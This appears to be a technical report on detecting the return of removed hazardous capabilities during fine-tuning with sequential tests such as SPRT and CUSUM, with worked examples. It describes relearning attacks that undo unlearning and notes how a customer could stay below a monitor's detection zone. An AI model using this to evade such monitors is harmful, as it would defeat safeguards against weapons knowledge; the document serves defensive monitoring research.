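# Detecting the return of a removed AI capability during fine-tuning with sequential statistical tests

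## The problem: a removed capability, a training run and a stream of measurements

Large language models learn from the text they train on, and some of what they learn could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers have methods for removing this knowledge, but customers and engineers usually train the models further on new data. This further training, called fine-tuning, can bring back what the developer removed, sometimes within a few dozen training steps.

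Sequential statistical tests analyze data that arrive one piece at a time. After each observation, the test either continues or stops with a verdict, and its design limits how often it stops wrongly. Engineers use these tests in quality control and to detect intrusions into computer systems. During fine-tuning, such a test would use measurements of the model taken at regular intervals and raise an alarm once they resembled those of a returning capability. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used one to detect the return of a hazardous capability that a developer had removed. Existing work includes the statistical theory, many experiments on how capabilities return, and some trials of monitors built for other changes in training.

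### How developers remove a capability

In this report, a removed capability is knowledge or skill that a developer has tried to take out of a model, often with only partial success.

One approach is unlearning: further training meant to make a model lose specific knowledge while keeping the rest. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, trained models on a loss (the quantity that training pushes down) with two terms:

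L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The forget term applies to hazardous text and pushes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, towards those of a novice in the subject. The retain term, weighted by α, applies to ordinary text and penalises any drift from the original model's activations. Training Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, with both terms cut its score on a test of hazardous biology from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

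The other approach is to filter the training data, so that the model never acquires the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched every training document for terms typical of dangerous biology. Their strictest filter discarded each document with two or more matches, about 8% of the pretraining data. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it judged harmless. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained. Whoever trains the original model must therefore do the filtering, whereas unlearning can be applied later.

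### Why the removal may not last

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and adjusts the model's weights slightly to fit that batch better. Relearning is the recovery of a removed capability through fine-tuning, whether intended or not.

Li and colleagues reported the problem alongside their own method. They unlearned cybersecurity knowledge from a model, fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text until the loss levelled off, and found that the score had recovered. A plausible reason is that unlearning often suppresses knowledge without erasing it. Tang and Khanna (2026) argue in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* that forgotten concepts can persist in a model's internal representations after they disappear from its output. They found that 32 steps of fine-tuning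 after unlearning with SimNPO, a mainstream method, closed more than half the gap between the unlearned model and the original.

A low score after unlearning is not enough to identify which models are vulnerable to relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes the same relearning attack on eleven unlearned versions of one model. Two that had lost the target knowledge with fairly little damage to their general behaviour regained 27 and 30 percentage points. Others regained little, but only because unlearning had also badly damaged their general behaviour.

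Filtered models regain a removed capability much more slowly. Those of O'Brien and colleagues showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text after the original training. So a capability can return even when nobody is trying to restore it, and the return can take tens of steps or thousands, depending on how the developer removed it. A monitor for an unlearned model has to test early and often. For a filtered model, the harder task is probably detecting a slow rise in scores.

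### WMDP, the usual measuring instrument

Most of these scores come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues built with specialists in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. One of the milder questions is about which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The version now in common use has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026).

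The evaluation software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that even a model that would otherwise refuse yields an answer this way, so refusals do not hide knowledge.

Blind guessing gives 25%, which is the floor in theory, but many unlearned models start well above it. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, brought one model's average down from 62.1% to 38.9% and counted this as competitive forgetting. Some questions can also be answered without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. They therefore also used a subset of 868 questions that excluded those three other models could answer from the options alone.

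WMDP is a proxy by design, since a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues collected questions on knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, borders on it or forms one component of it. They also set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and their models scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning. That is decent evidence that the proxy tracks hazardous *knowledge*, but it doesn't show that the proxy tracks hazardous ability. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks what an attacker needs, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the same reservation about the chemistry questions. An alarm based on WMDP is therefore a reason to examine the model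 properly, but a poor basis for concluding that a hazardous ability has returned.

### Who is in a position to monitor

Monitoring requires access to the model while it trains. Developers have this access when they fine-tune their own models. So do providers of hosted fine-tuning, where the customer uploads data and the training runs on the provider's machines. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard arrangement, in which the customer chooses the data and the provider controls everything else, including the training algorithm and its settings.

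OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027. Other services fine-tune open-weight models, which anyone can download. Thinking Machines offers fine-tuning of such models, some with more than a trillion parameters, and lets customers download the trained weights. After that, the provider can no longer take measurements, and no one can recall the copies. An alarm is also less useful during the run, because a customer whose job is stopped can download the public base model and repeat the training elsewhere. The case for monitoring is therefore strongest when a model's weights never leave the provider.

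Providers already run checks, mostly before and after training, but these don't cover the training run itself. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure cloud service describes screening the training data, then evaluating the finished model before deployment. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) also lists moderation of the model in use among current approaches, and calls all of them "point-wise".

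### The monitoring loop

A monitor that does examine the run would repeat a short cycle:

1. Train for a fixed number of steps.
2. Save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's state at that moment.
3. Measure the checkpoint on a probe set, a fixed bank of questions or texts, and reduce the result to one number, the monitored signal. It could be accuracy, loss or some score computed from activations.
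4. Use that number to update a running statistic.
5. Continue training if the statistic is below its threshold. Otherwise pause the run and give the checkpoint a full evaluation.

Engineers already save checkpoints to resume interrupted training runs, so the loop needs little new infrastructure. The right spacing is less obvious. A code example in Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* saves a checkpoint at step 100. If checkpoints were spaced 100 steps apart, a capability that is halfway back by step 32 would have returned before the monitor took its first measurement.

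Measuring more often takes more compute, which gives a provider a reason to use fewer probe questions, and that makes scores noisier. For a model near 25% accuracy, the standard 95% margin of error is about ±2.4 points with 1,273 questions and ±8.5 points with 100. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives margins of similar size for real models, around 2 points on the biology part of WMDP and more than 4 on the smaller chemistry part. These margins somewhat overstate the difficulty because they describe how much a score would vary with a fresh draw of questions. A monitor gives every checkpoint the same questions, so much of that variation cancels when checkpoints are compared. The remaining noise comes from individual answers changing between checkpoints, and a provider would have to measure it on its own runs.

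### Three different questions

Three questions about a removed capability are easy to confuse. The first is whether the model has the capability now. A single test on a single model can answer that, as when a provider evaluates a finished model. The second is whether the capability has returned during this run. Answering that while the run is still going is online change detection, which uses all the measurements so far, in order. The third is when the capability returned. Analyzing the complete record after the run usually locates the change more accurately than online detection does, and could help a provider trace which part of the data caused it, but it comes too late to intervene in the run.

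In the online problem, a false alarm is an alarm raised when the capability has not returned, and a miss is a run in which the capability returns but no alarm is raised. The change point is the unknown moment when the signal starts to behave differently, and the detection delay is the number of observations from the change point to the alarm. Lead time is the time from the alarm to the moment when the capability passes a level that the provider has declared unacceptable.

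Suppose a provider measures every 10 steps and sets its limit at 50% accuracy. The score begins to climb just after step 40, the alarm sounds at step 60, and the score passes 50% at step 75. The delay is two observations and the lead time is 15 steps. If the alarm had sounded at step 90, the lead time would have been minus 15, too late to stop the run before the score passed the limit. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. Each false alarm delays a customer's job and requires a full evaluation, which is tolerable occasionally but unworkable if it happens to most jobs.

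### Why an ordinary test fails when repeated

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run on a harmless job. The obvious monitor, which runs a standard test at every checkpoint and raises an alarm at any significant result, therefore has a higher chance of at least one false alarm over the whole job. If the tests were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.95^k for k checkpoints, or 40% for 10, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50. At that rate, a provider with 1,000 harmless jobs of 20 checkpoints each would stop about 640 of them.

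Real checkpoints are not independent, since neighbouring ones share most of their weights and are tested on the same questions. The true false-alarm rate for 20 looks therefore probably lies between 5% and 64%, and narrowing that range would require studying real runs. Pooling all the data so far and retesting the pool at each look makes false alarms build up more slowly, but with enough looks one is still practically certain.

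A crude fix is to divide the 5% among the checkpoints, so that each of 20 checkpoints gets a test at the 0.25% level. This holds the overall rate to 5%, even if the checkpoints are dependent, but it makes the monitor slower to detect a real rise. If the signal has a standard deviation of 2 points, the rise needed to trigger an alarm goes from 3.3 points to 5.6. Worse, the monitor still tests each checkpoint separately. Ten consecutive checkpoints that were each one standard deviation above the baseline would not trigger an alarm, although independent noise would produce an average that high less than once in a thousand times. The classical sequential tests, the SPRT and CUSUM, add up small pieces of evidence like these.

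### Why "has the model changed?" is the wrong null hypothesis

A statistical test needs a null hypothesis, a description of how the data behave when there is nothing to report. Fine-tuning is meant to change the model, so a monitor whose null hypothesis is "the model has not changed" would correctly raise an alarm on every job, whether or not the removed capability had returned.

Harmless training also changes the signals a provider might monitor. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment that tracked a model's loss on harmful text at each step of two kinds of fine-tuning. The loss fell sharply when the model was trained on harmful examples and rose slightly when it was trained on an ordinary sentiment-classification dataset. A test for *any* departure from the starting value would eventually flag both runs. The experiment concerned a model's willingness to answer harmful requests, not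 removed knowledge, but the same statistical problem applies.

Accuracy on WMDP can also overstate a model's hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, expecting this to suppress the capability further, but scores often rose. They guess that biology-related text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. If so, a customer who fine-tunes on a harmless biology dataset could raise the score without restoring any hazardous knowledge.

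The useful null hypothesis is that the monitored signal follows its benign baseline, which is how it behaves, including any drift, during harmless fine-tuning. A run is harmless in this sense if the removed capability does not return. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, so an alarm on that run would have been correct. A provider would have to build its baseline from past runs in which a full evaluation confirmed that the capability had not returned, and those runs would have to resemble the jobs its customers submit.

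## Theory of the SPRT and CUSUM, with a worked example

The benign baseline describes the monitored signal while the capability is still absent. The SPRT and CUSUM also need a description of the signal after the capability returns, because both tests compare how well the two descriptions fit the latest observations.

Suppose a provider gives the model 100 multiple-choice questions at each checkpoint and never repeats a question within a run. During harmless fine-tuning the model gets 30% right, about the same as the Zephyr model of Li and colleagues after unlearning, so the benign rate is 0.30. The provider wants an alarm if the true rate rises to 40% or more, so it tunes the test for a rate of 0.40, called the design alternative.

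### The weight of one answer

The log-likelihood ratio of an answer is the logarithm of how much more probable that answer is if the capability has returned than if it has not:

- a right answer: ln(0.40 / 0.30) = +0.288
- a wrong answer: ln(0.60 / 0.70) = −0.154

A right answer weighs more because right answers would become a third more common after the change, while wrong answers would become only a seventh rarer. For independent answers the probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add. A checkpoint with k right answers out of 100 contributes

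ℓ = 0.288k − 0.154(100 − k).

With unrounded weights, a checkpoint with 30 right answers contributes −2.16 and one with 40 contributes +2.26. These are also the average contributions when the true rate is 0.30 and 0.40. The average after the change, 2.26 per checkpoint or 0.0226 per question, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two descriptions, which measures how quickly evidence builds up. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that the average log-likelihood ratio is negative before the change and positive after it if both descriptions are correct. A running sum therefore tends to fall during harmless training and rise once the capability is back.

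### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Sequential analysis began with tests of anti-aircraft gunnery during the Second World War, according to *Sequential Analysis* (Lai, 2001). Firing every planned round was wasteful when the first few hundred had already made the result clear. Abraham Wald developed a stopping rule for such tests in 1943 and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945).

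The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) adds up the log-likelihood ratios as the observations arrive and stops when the sum leaves an interval. The provider chooses two error rates in advance: α, the chance of declaring a return that hasn't happened, and β, the chance of clearing a model whose capability is back. The thresholds are

- upper: ln((1 − β) / α), where the test declares that the capability has returned
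- lower: ln(β / (1 − α)), where it declares the model benign.

The upper threshold can be derived from the sequences of answers that end there. Together they have probability 1 − β if the capability has returned and α if it has not. If the sum stops exactly on the threshold, each sequence is more probable under "returned" by the same factor, so that factor must equal (1 − β)/α. The lower threshold follows in the same way. In practice the sum usually goes a little past the threshold, and this excess, the *overshoot*, makes the formulas slightly inexact, though the actual error rates are generally no higher than α and β.

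In this example, the model answers questions one at a time at a single checkpoint. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the thresholds are 4.55 and −2.99. The average length of the test follows from Wald's identity (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, *Quickest Change Detection*): the average final value of the sum equals the average number of observations times the average step.

If the true rate is 0.40, the sum ends near 4.55 in 95% of tests and near −2.99 in the other 5%, for an average of 4.18. Dividing this by the average step of 0.0226 gives about 185 questions. If the true rate is 0.30, the average final value is −2.91 and the average step is −0.0216, which gives about 135 questions. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 350. These averages ignore overshoot. So do the general formulas that Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) derive in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time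 in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, which apply to cases where overshoot becomes negligible.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that any test with error rates no higher than the SPRT's needs at least as many observations on average, both when the null hypothesis is true and when the alternative is. Such a test therefore cannot be faster on average than the SPRT on benign models, even if it is slower on the rest. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, call this property "extraordinary" and note that it requires independent observations with the same distribution throughout.

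The theorem covers only the two rates for which the provider designed the test. If the true rate lies between them, the evidence is ambiguous and the SPRT can run for a long time. Lai warns that it can then need considerably more questions on average than the best fixed-size test. In the example, at a true rate of 0.349, the SPRT still needs fewer, roughly 307 on average compared with 350 for the fixed-size test. But if the provider tightened both error rates to 0.1%, the SPRT would need about 1,075 questions on average at the same true rate, and the fixed-size test about 860. Capping the number of questions would prevent very long tests but make the results somewhat less accurate.

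### Why a change during the run needs a different test

The SPRT is suited to testing whether a paused checkpoint has the capability, because it assumes that every observation comes from the same distribution. The capability may return partway through a training run, which would break that assumption, so the SPRT is a poor fit for monitoring the whole run.

An ordinary SPRT applied to the stream of checkpoints would probably reach its lower threshold within the first two, classify the model as benign and stop. No test would then be running if the capability returned at checkpoint 21. Removing the lower threshold keeps the test running, but the alarm then comes later the longer training has been harmless. The sum falls by 2.16 per checkpoint during harmless training, so after 20 checkpoints it is near −43. Once the capability returns, the sum rises by 2.26 per checkpoint and needs about 22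 checkpoints to reach an alarm threshold of 6.9, compared with about three if it had started from zero.

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, published the remedy in 1954. The cumulative sum test (CUSUM) never lets the sum fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ℓ_t), with S_0 = 0,

where ℓ_t is the log-likelihood ratio of checkpoint t. The alarm sounds when S_t reaches a threshold h.

The reset accounts for not knowing when the capability returned. If the provider knew that the change came at checkpoint k, the right statistic would be the sum of log-likelihood ratios from k onwards, since earlier checkpoints contain no evidence about the returned capability. Since k is unknown, the provider can compute this sum for every possible k and keep the largest. The formula with the reset produces exactly this maximum, because a total below zero is worse than a fresh start. Equivalently, as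 Lai describes, a new SPRT with only an upper threshold starts at every checkpoint. CUSUM sounds the alarm as soon as any of these tests reaches its threshold, but the provider has to store only one number.

In an invented run, the threshold is h = ln 1000 = 6.91, and the true rate rises from 0.30 to 0.40 between checkpoints 5 and 6.

| Checkpoint | Right answers out of 100 | Log-likelihood ratio | CUSUM |
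|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | −3.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 33 | −0.83 | 0 |
| 3 | 31 | −1.72 | 0 |
| 4 | 36 | +0.49 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 27 | −3.49 | 0 |
| 6 | 41 | +2.70 | 2.70 |
| 7 | 37 | +0.93 | 3.63 |
| 8 | 42 | +3.14 | 6.77 |
| 9 | 39 | +1.82 | 8.59, alarm |

The CUSUM raises an alarm at the fourth checkpoint after the change, although none of the four scores is unusual on its own. Without the resets, the sum at checkpoint 9 would be zero.

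### The guarantee against false alarms

If CUSUM ran forever, it would eventually raise a false alarm by chance, so it has no overall false-alarm probability comparable to α. The usual measure is the average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. For CUSUM, this is at least e^h. The result goes back to Gary Lorden, and *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) gives a compact proof.

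The proof starts from likelihood ratios before taking logarithms. Under the benign baseline, a right answer has probability 0.30 and multiplies the evidence by 4/3, while a wrong answer has probability 0.70 and multiplies it by 6/7. The average factor is

0.30 × 4/3 + 0.70 × 6/7 = 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.

The product of many such factors also has an expected value of 1. It is the simplest example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null is at most 1, no matter when one stops. By a standard inequality, the product has at most a 1 in c chance of ever reaching c. The CUSUM statistic is the logarithm of such a product, restarted at each reset, so each start has at most a 1 in e^h chance of reaching h. A false alarm therefore takes at least e^h starts on average, and because each start uses at least one checkpoint, it also takes at least e^h checkpoints on average.

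With h = ln 1000, the average run length is therefore at least 1,000 checkpoints, or 50 harmless jobs of 20 checkpoints each. By the same argument, a single job has 20 possible starting points, each with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an alarm, so the chance of any false alarm during the job is at most 2%, compared with as much as 64% for the repeated 5% test.

The e^h bound is conservative because it ignores overshoot and counts every start as if it lasted only one checkpoint. Wang and Xie describe a sharper approximation, which gives about 5,000 checkpoints here if we treat the scores as normally distributed. A provider content with a true average of 1,000 could therefore lower h to about 5.3 and shorten the delay by a little under one checkpoint. However, that refinement relies on a detailed model of the noise, while the e^h bound needs only independent observations and a correct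 benign distribution, and holds even if the design alternative is wrong.

The guarantee is measured in updates of the sum, so if the provider updated CUSUM after every answer with the same h, the guarantee would cover 1,000 answers, or just ten checkpoints.

### Lorden's criterion and the expected delay

Detection delay depends partly on what happened before the change. If noise has already pushed the sum to 5 when the capability returns, the alarm will come sooner than if the sum is at zero. To compare tests fairly, we have to specify which case we are using.

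Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, chose the worst. If T is the time of the alarm and ν the change point, the criterion is

sup_ν ess sup E_ν[(T − ν + 1)⁺ | X_1, …, X_{ν−1}].

The inner part is the average number of observations from the change to the alarm, given everything observed before the change, with alarms before the change counted as zero. The two suprema take the worst case over histories and change points. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes the result as the longest average delay, guaranteed regardless of how the observations behaved before the change. The aim is to minimise this quantity among all tests whose average run length is at least a chosen γ.

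For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero when the change occurs, since any other history leaves it closer to the threshold h. The worst-case delay is therefore the average time the sum takes to rise from zero to h after the change, which is easy to compute or simulate. The reset also prevents a long harmless period from making the delay any longer than this.

Lorden proved that CUSUM is optimal under this criterion in the limit of very rare false alarms. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, showed that it is optimal even without that limit. If the provider sets h so that the average run length is exactly γ, no test with an average run length of at least γ has a smaller worst-case delay. Xie and colleagues point out that the criterion is pessimistic. Moshe Pollak's milder criterion averages over the histories that haven't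 yet caused an alarm, and under it CUSUM is optimal only in the limit of very rare false alarms.

To first order, the best achievable delay is

delay ≈ ln γ / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per observation. With γ = 1,000 and D = 2.26 per checkpoint, this gives 6.91 / 2.26 = 3.1 checkpoints.

The average delay is actually closer to four checkpoints. The formula becomes accurate as γ grows without limit, but here the sum rises by about a third of the threshold at each checkpoint, so it can overshoot the threshold by enough to matter. Wang and Xie bound the delay between h/D and (h + expected overshoot)/D. If we treat the scores as normally distributed, these bounds are 3.1 and 3.9, and a closer approximation gives 3.8. This count includes the first checkpoint after the change, which is the earliest point at which the provider could have noticed anything. If the checkpoints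 are ten training steps apart, the alarm therefore comes about 28 steps after that first checkpoint on average.

Even so, the formula is a good guide to the tradeoffs a provider faces. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only ln 10 / 2.26, or about one checkpoint, to the delay. Detecting smaller changes takes much longer. With 0.35 as the design alternative instead of 0.40, the rise is half as large, but D falls to about a quarter of its value and the first-order delay grows from 3.1 to 12 checkpoints. Doubling the number of questions at each checkpoint would halve that delay. A provider with a fixed amount of compute therefore gains much more from a signal that clearly separates returned from benign models than from tolerating more false alarms.

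### When the true rate is not 0.40

A returning capability may not stop at the level the provider designed the test for. The provider can calculate how the sum would behave at other true rates with the same weights and threshold. The approximate averages below allow for overshoot and assume that the sum starts at zero.

| True rate | Average change in the sum per checkpoint | Average number of checkpoints to an alarm |
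|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −2.16 | 5,000 |
| 0.33 | −0.83 | 100 |
| 0.35 | +0.05 | 18 |
| 0.40 | +2.26 | 3.8 |
| 0.45 | +4.47 | 2.2 |
| 0.50 | +6.68 | 1.6 |
| 0.61 | +11.54 | 1.0 |

At an accuracy of 0.61, close to what Das and Roy's model scored before unlearning, the alarm nearly always comes at the first checkpoint, because 51 right answers out of 100 are enough to trigger it when the CUSUM statistic starts from zero. Underestimating how far the capability will return therefore does little harm. The test's weights for right and wrong answers are no longer ideal, but the larger signal more than compensates.

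The sum drifts neither up nor down on average at a rate of 0.154 / (0.288 + 0.154) = 0.349. Below this rate it drifts downwards, so the monitor by design counts a lasting rise from 0.30 to 0.34 as closer to benign than to returned. Chance fluctuations can still trigger an alarm, which is why the averages in the table stay finite, but a provider can't rely on getting one within a run of 20 checkpoints. A customer who could keep the score just under 0.349 would have a good chance of passing unnoticed.

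The provider sets the blind zone by choosing the design alternative. Lowering the alternative from 0.40 to 0.35 reduces the break-even rate to about 0.325. Small rises become detectable, but harmless drift is more likely to set off the alarm. Wang and Xie say the post-change distribution can describe either a particular anomaly or the smallest change one wants to detect. For a removed capability, the smallest change is probably the better choice, since nobody knows beforehand how much of the capability will return.

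### Simpler charts

Walter Shewhart's control chart, from the 1920s, is the simplest alternative. It raises an alarm whenever a single observation crosses a limit and ignores earlier observations. Xie and colleagues call this "information loss", and Veeravalli and Banerjee warn of unacceptable delays in detecting small changes.

In the example, a limit of 47 right answers out of 100 gives a false alarm about once in 3,900 checkpoints, slightly more often than CUSUM does. At a true rate of 0.40, a checkpoint reaches that limit 9% of the time, so the average delay is about 11 checkpoints, compared with 3.8 for CUSUM. All four post-change scores in the invented run are below 47.

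CUSUM loses its advantage when the change is large. At a true rate of 0.50, the single-checkpoint limit takes 1.3 checkpoints on average to raise an alarm, and CUSUM takes 1.6. Xie and colleagues note that Shewhart's chart is optimal for a different goal, maximising the chance of detecting a change at the moment it occurs. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* describes a relearning attack in which two unlearned models regained 27 and 30 percentage points. For gains that large, a single-checkpoint limit would do about as well as CUSUM once the gain is complete. CUSUM is more useful while the rise is still small, or for filtered models that relearn slowly. A provider can also run both, but false alarms will be somewhat more frequent.

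Between the two lies the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which blends each new score x_t with the previous average:

z_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)z_{t−1}.

With λ = 0.2, the latest checkpoint has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and so on. The standard deviation of z_t settles at one third of that of a single score, or about 1.5 points, so a limit three standard deviations above the baseline is near 34.6%. If the true rate jumps to 40%, z_t averages 32.0%, 33.6% and 34.9% over the next three checkpoints, crossing the limit at the third. This is close to CUSUM's performance, and the provider doesn't need an explicit model of the returned capability. However, the choice of λ still determines which changes the chart detects quickly. z_t can also be below the baseline when the change comes, which delays detection, whereas CUSUM's reset prevents this delay.

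Other statistics have similar theoretical support. The Shiryaev–Roberts test adds the likelihood ratios for all possible change points, whereas CUSUM takes the largest, and its detection delay has the same first-order limit. Lai also shows that a sum of log-likelihood ratios over a recent window can match CUSUM in the limit if the window is slightly longer than ln γ / D, which is a few checkpoints in the example. For a provider, the choice among these tests is probably less of a concern than the gap between the theory and a real training run.

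### Assumptions that a training run breaks

The theory above assumes that the observations are independent, both distributions are known, and the change is abrupt and permanent. Fine-tuning violates each of these assumptions to some degree, and some violations harm the tests more than others.

The example used fresh questions at each checkpoint to keep the answers independent, but at 100 questions per checkpoint, the biology part of WMDP would last for only 12 checkpoints. Reusing one fixed set of 100 means the answers are no longer independent, because a model that answers a question correctly at one checkpoint will often do so at the next. About one random set in twelve would contain at least 37 questions that a model with a true rate of 0.30 happens to get right. If the score stayed at 37 throughout a harmless run, CUSUM would add 0.93 each time and raise an alarm at the eighth checkpoint.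 The test can avoid this by using the set's own starting score as the baseline and that score's normal variation between checkpoints as the noise.

Fresh questions would not remove all the dependence between scores, because harmless training can move the true rate up or down for many checkpoints at a time. CUSUM would add up these small, persistent deviations as if each were new evidence. The method can still work with dependent data. Lai reports a proof that the first-order delay result holds quite generally for such data, provided that each log-likelihood ratio is conditional on the earlier observations. To compute those ratios, the provider would need a trustworthy model of how one checkpoint's score predicts the next.

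An error in the benign distribution does the most harm. If harmless fine-tuning raises the rate from 0.30 to 0.33, the average time to a false alarm drops from about 5,000 checkpoints to 100. Such a rise is plausible, since O'Brien and colleagues saw scores go up when they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents. Borrowing a baseline from another model would be worse. Das and Roy's unlearned model scored 38.9% on average. On that model, a monitor built for a benign rate of 0.30 would add 1.77 to the sum per checkpoint and stop almost every harmless job within about ten checkpoints, most of them much sooner. The e^h guarantee does not hold in these cases, because the average likelihood ratio is no longer 1.

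Violating the assumption of an abrupt change is less serious. Suppose the rate climbs from 0.30 by one percentage point per checkpoint. CUSUM stays near zero until the rate passes 0.349, then starts to rise. On the average path, it reaches the alarm threshold of 6.91 at the tenth checkpoint, when the rate is 0.40. If the provider's limit is 50% accuracy, the alarm comes ten checkpoints before the rate reaches that limit. Delay is hard to define because such a run has no single change point, but the alarm is still useful.

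A faster climb can leave no lead time. If the rate rises by ten points per checkpoint, it is 0.40 at the first and 0.50 at the second. The sum rises to 2.26 and then to 8.94, so the alarm comes just as the score reaches the limit. Measuring four times as often, with 100 questions each time, would raise the alarm earlier, at a score of 45%, but would take four times as many questions.

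## Theory for unknown distributions, drifting baselines and many runs

The CUSUM in the worked example needs two numbers, the accuracy during harmless fine-tuning (0.30) and the accuracy after the capability returns (0.40), and a real provider would know neither for certain. The accuracy after the return depends on how the developer removed the capability. When Das and Roy put unlearned models through 100 steps of the same adversarial fine-tuning, one reached 58.4% on the biology questions and another, unlearned by a different method, reached 64.5%. The accuracy during harmless fine-tuning can change during the run, because harmless training also shifts scores. The scores of neighbouring checkpoints are also correlated. Statisticians have worked on all of these problems, mostly for factories, sensor networks and deployed prediction models. Their methods carry over to fine-tuning fairly well,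 but all of them need a reliable description of harmless training.

### When the level of recovery is unknown

The easiest remedy is to run one CUSUM for each plausible recovery level and average their likelihood ratios, not the logarithms of those ratios. Suppose the provider gives equal weight to levels of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. If the model gets 50 of 100 questions right at some checkpoint, the log-likelihood ratios for the three levels are 6.68, 8.72 and 6.68, and the logarithm of the averaged ratios is 7.85. With a threshold of 6.91, this mixture raises an alarm at that checkpoint, while the CUSUM for 0.40 alone falls just short.

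The mixture performs nearly as well as the best of the three CUSUMs. An average of three positive numbers is at least a third of the largest, so on the logarithmic scale the mixture is at most ln 3, or about 1.1, below the best one. At a true rate of 0.40, the sum gains that much in half a checkpoint.

Wang and Xie describe an alternative, the generalised likelihood ratio. For every possible change point, it uses whichever recovery level best fits the data since then, so the provider needn't list any levels. But choosing the level after seeing the data makes the ratio too large on average. After one right answer, the best-fitting level is 100% and the ratio is 1/0.30 = 3.33; after one wrong answer, the best fit is no change and the ratio is 1. Under the benign baseline, the ratio averages 0.30 × 3.33 + 0.70 × 1 = 1.70, whereas a proper likelihood ratio averages 1. The e^h guarantee therefore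 fails, and the provider has to find a higher threshold by other means.

For a short list of levels, Halme and Koivunen's review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) fixes this by raising the threshold for each level according to its weight, which here means adding ln 3 to all three. The review reports that both this version and the mixture have a worst-case delay within a constant of the best achievable, whichever level on the list is right.

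A provider could also estimate the recovery level for each checkpoint from earlier checkpoints only, which keeps the average ratio at 1. This method suits long, slow changes, but in a job with 20 checkpoints the estimate would still be poor when the provider needed it most, so a mixture is probably the better choice.

### Evidence as a bet

These methods still assume that the provider knows the exact chance of a right answer while the capability is absent. An e-process requires much weaker assumptions. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) presents e-processes as a generalisation of likelihood ratios. An e-process is easiest to picture as a gambler's wealth.

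The gambler starts with £1 and bets against the null hypothesis, which here is that the model has at most a 30% chance of answering the next question correctly. At fair odds for a 30% chance, each £1 staked on a right answer returns £3.33 if the model is right. On every question, the gambler stakes one seventh of their current money on a right answer. A right answer then multiplies their money by 6/7 + 3.33/7 ≈ 4/3, and a wrong answer multiplies it by 6/7. After the sequence right, wrong, right, right, wrong, the gambler has £1 × (4/3)³ × (6/7)² ≈ £1.74.

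The factors 4/3 and 6/7 are the likelihood ratios from the worked example, so nothing changes for a model at exactly 30%, but the bet is also safe at lower rates. If the true chance of a correct answer is 25%, the average factor is 0.98 and the gambler loses money on average. The chance can vary from question to question and depend on everything that came before, provided it never exceeds 30%. Shin and colleagues use this to monitor a basketball team whose chance of winning drifts with form and injuries. A model's accuracy during harmless fine-tuning could drift in a similar way.

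Ville's inequality, which also underlies the e^h guarantee, limits false alarms. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches c is at most 1/c. For example, if a gambler who starts with £1 and quits on reaching £100 succeeded more than once in 100 attempts, they would end with more than £1 on average, which no strategy can achieve when every bet is fair or worse. A provider can therefore check the wealth after every question and stop at any time without weakening the guarantee. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

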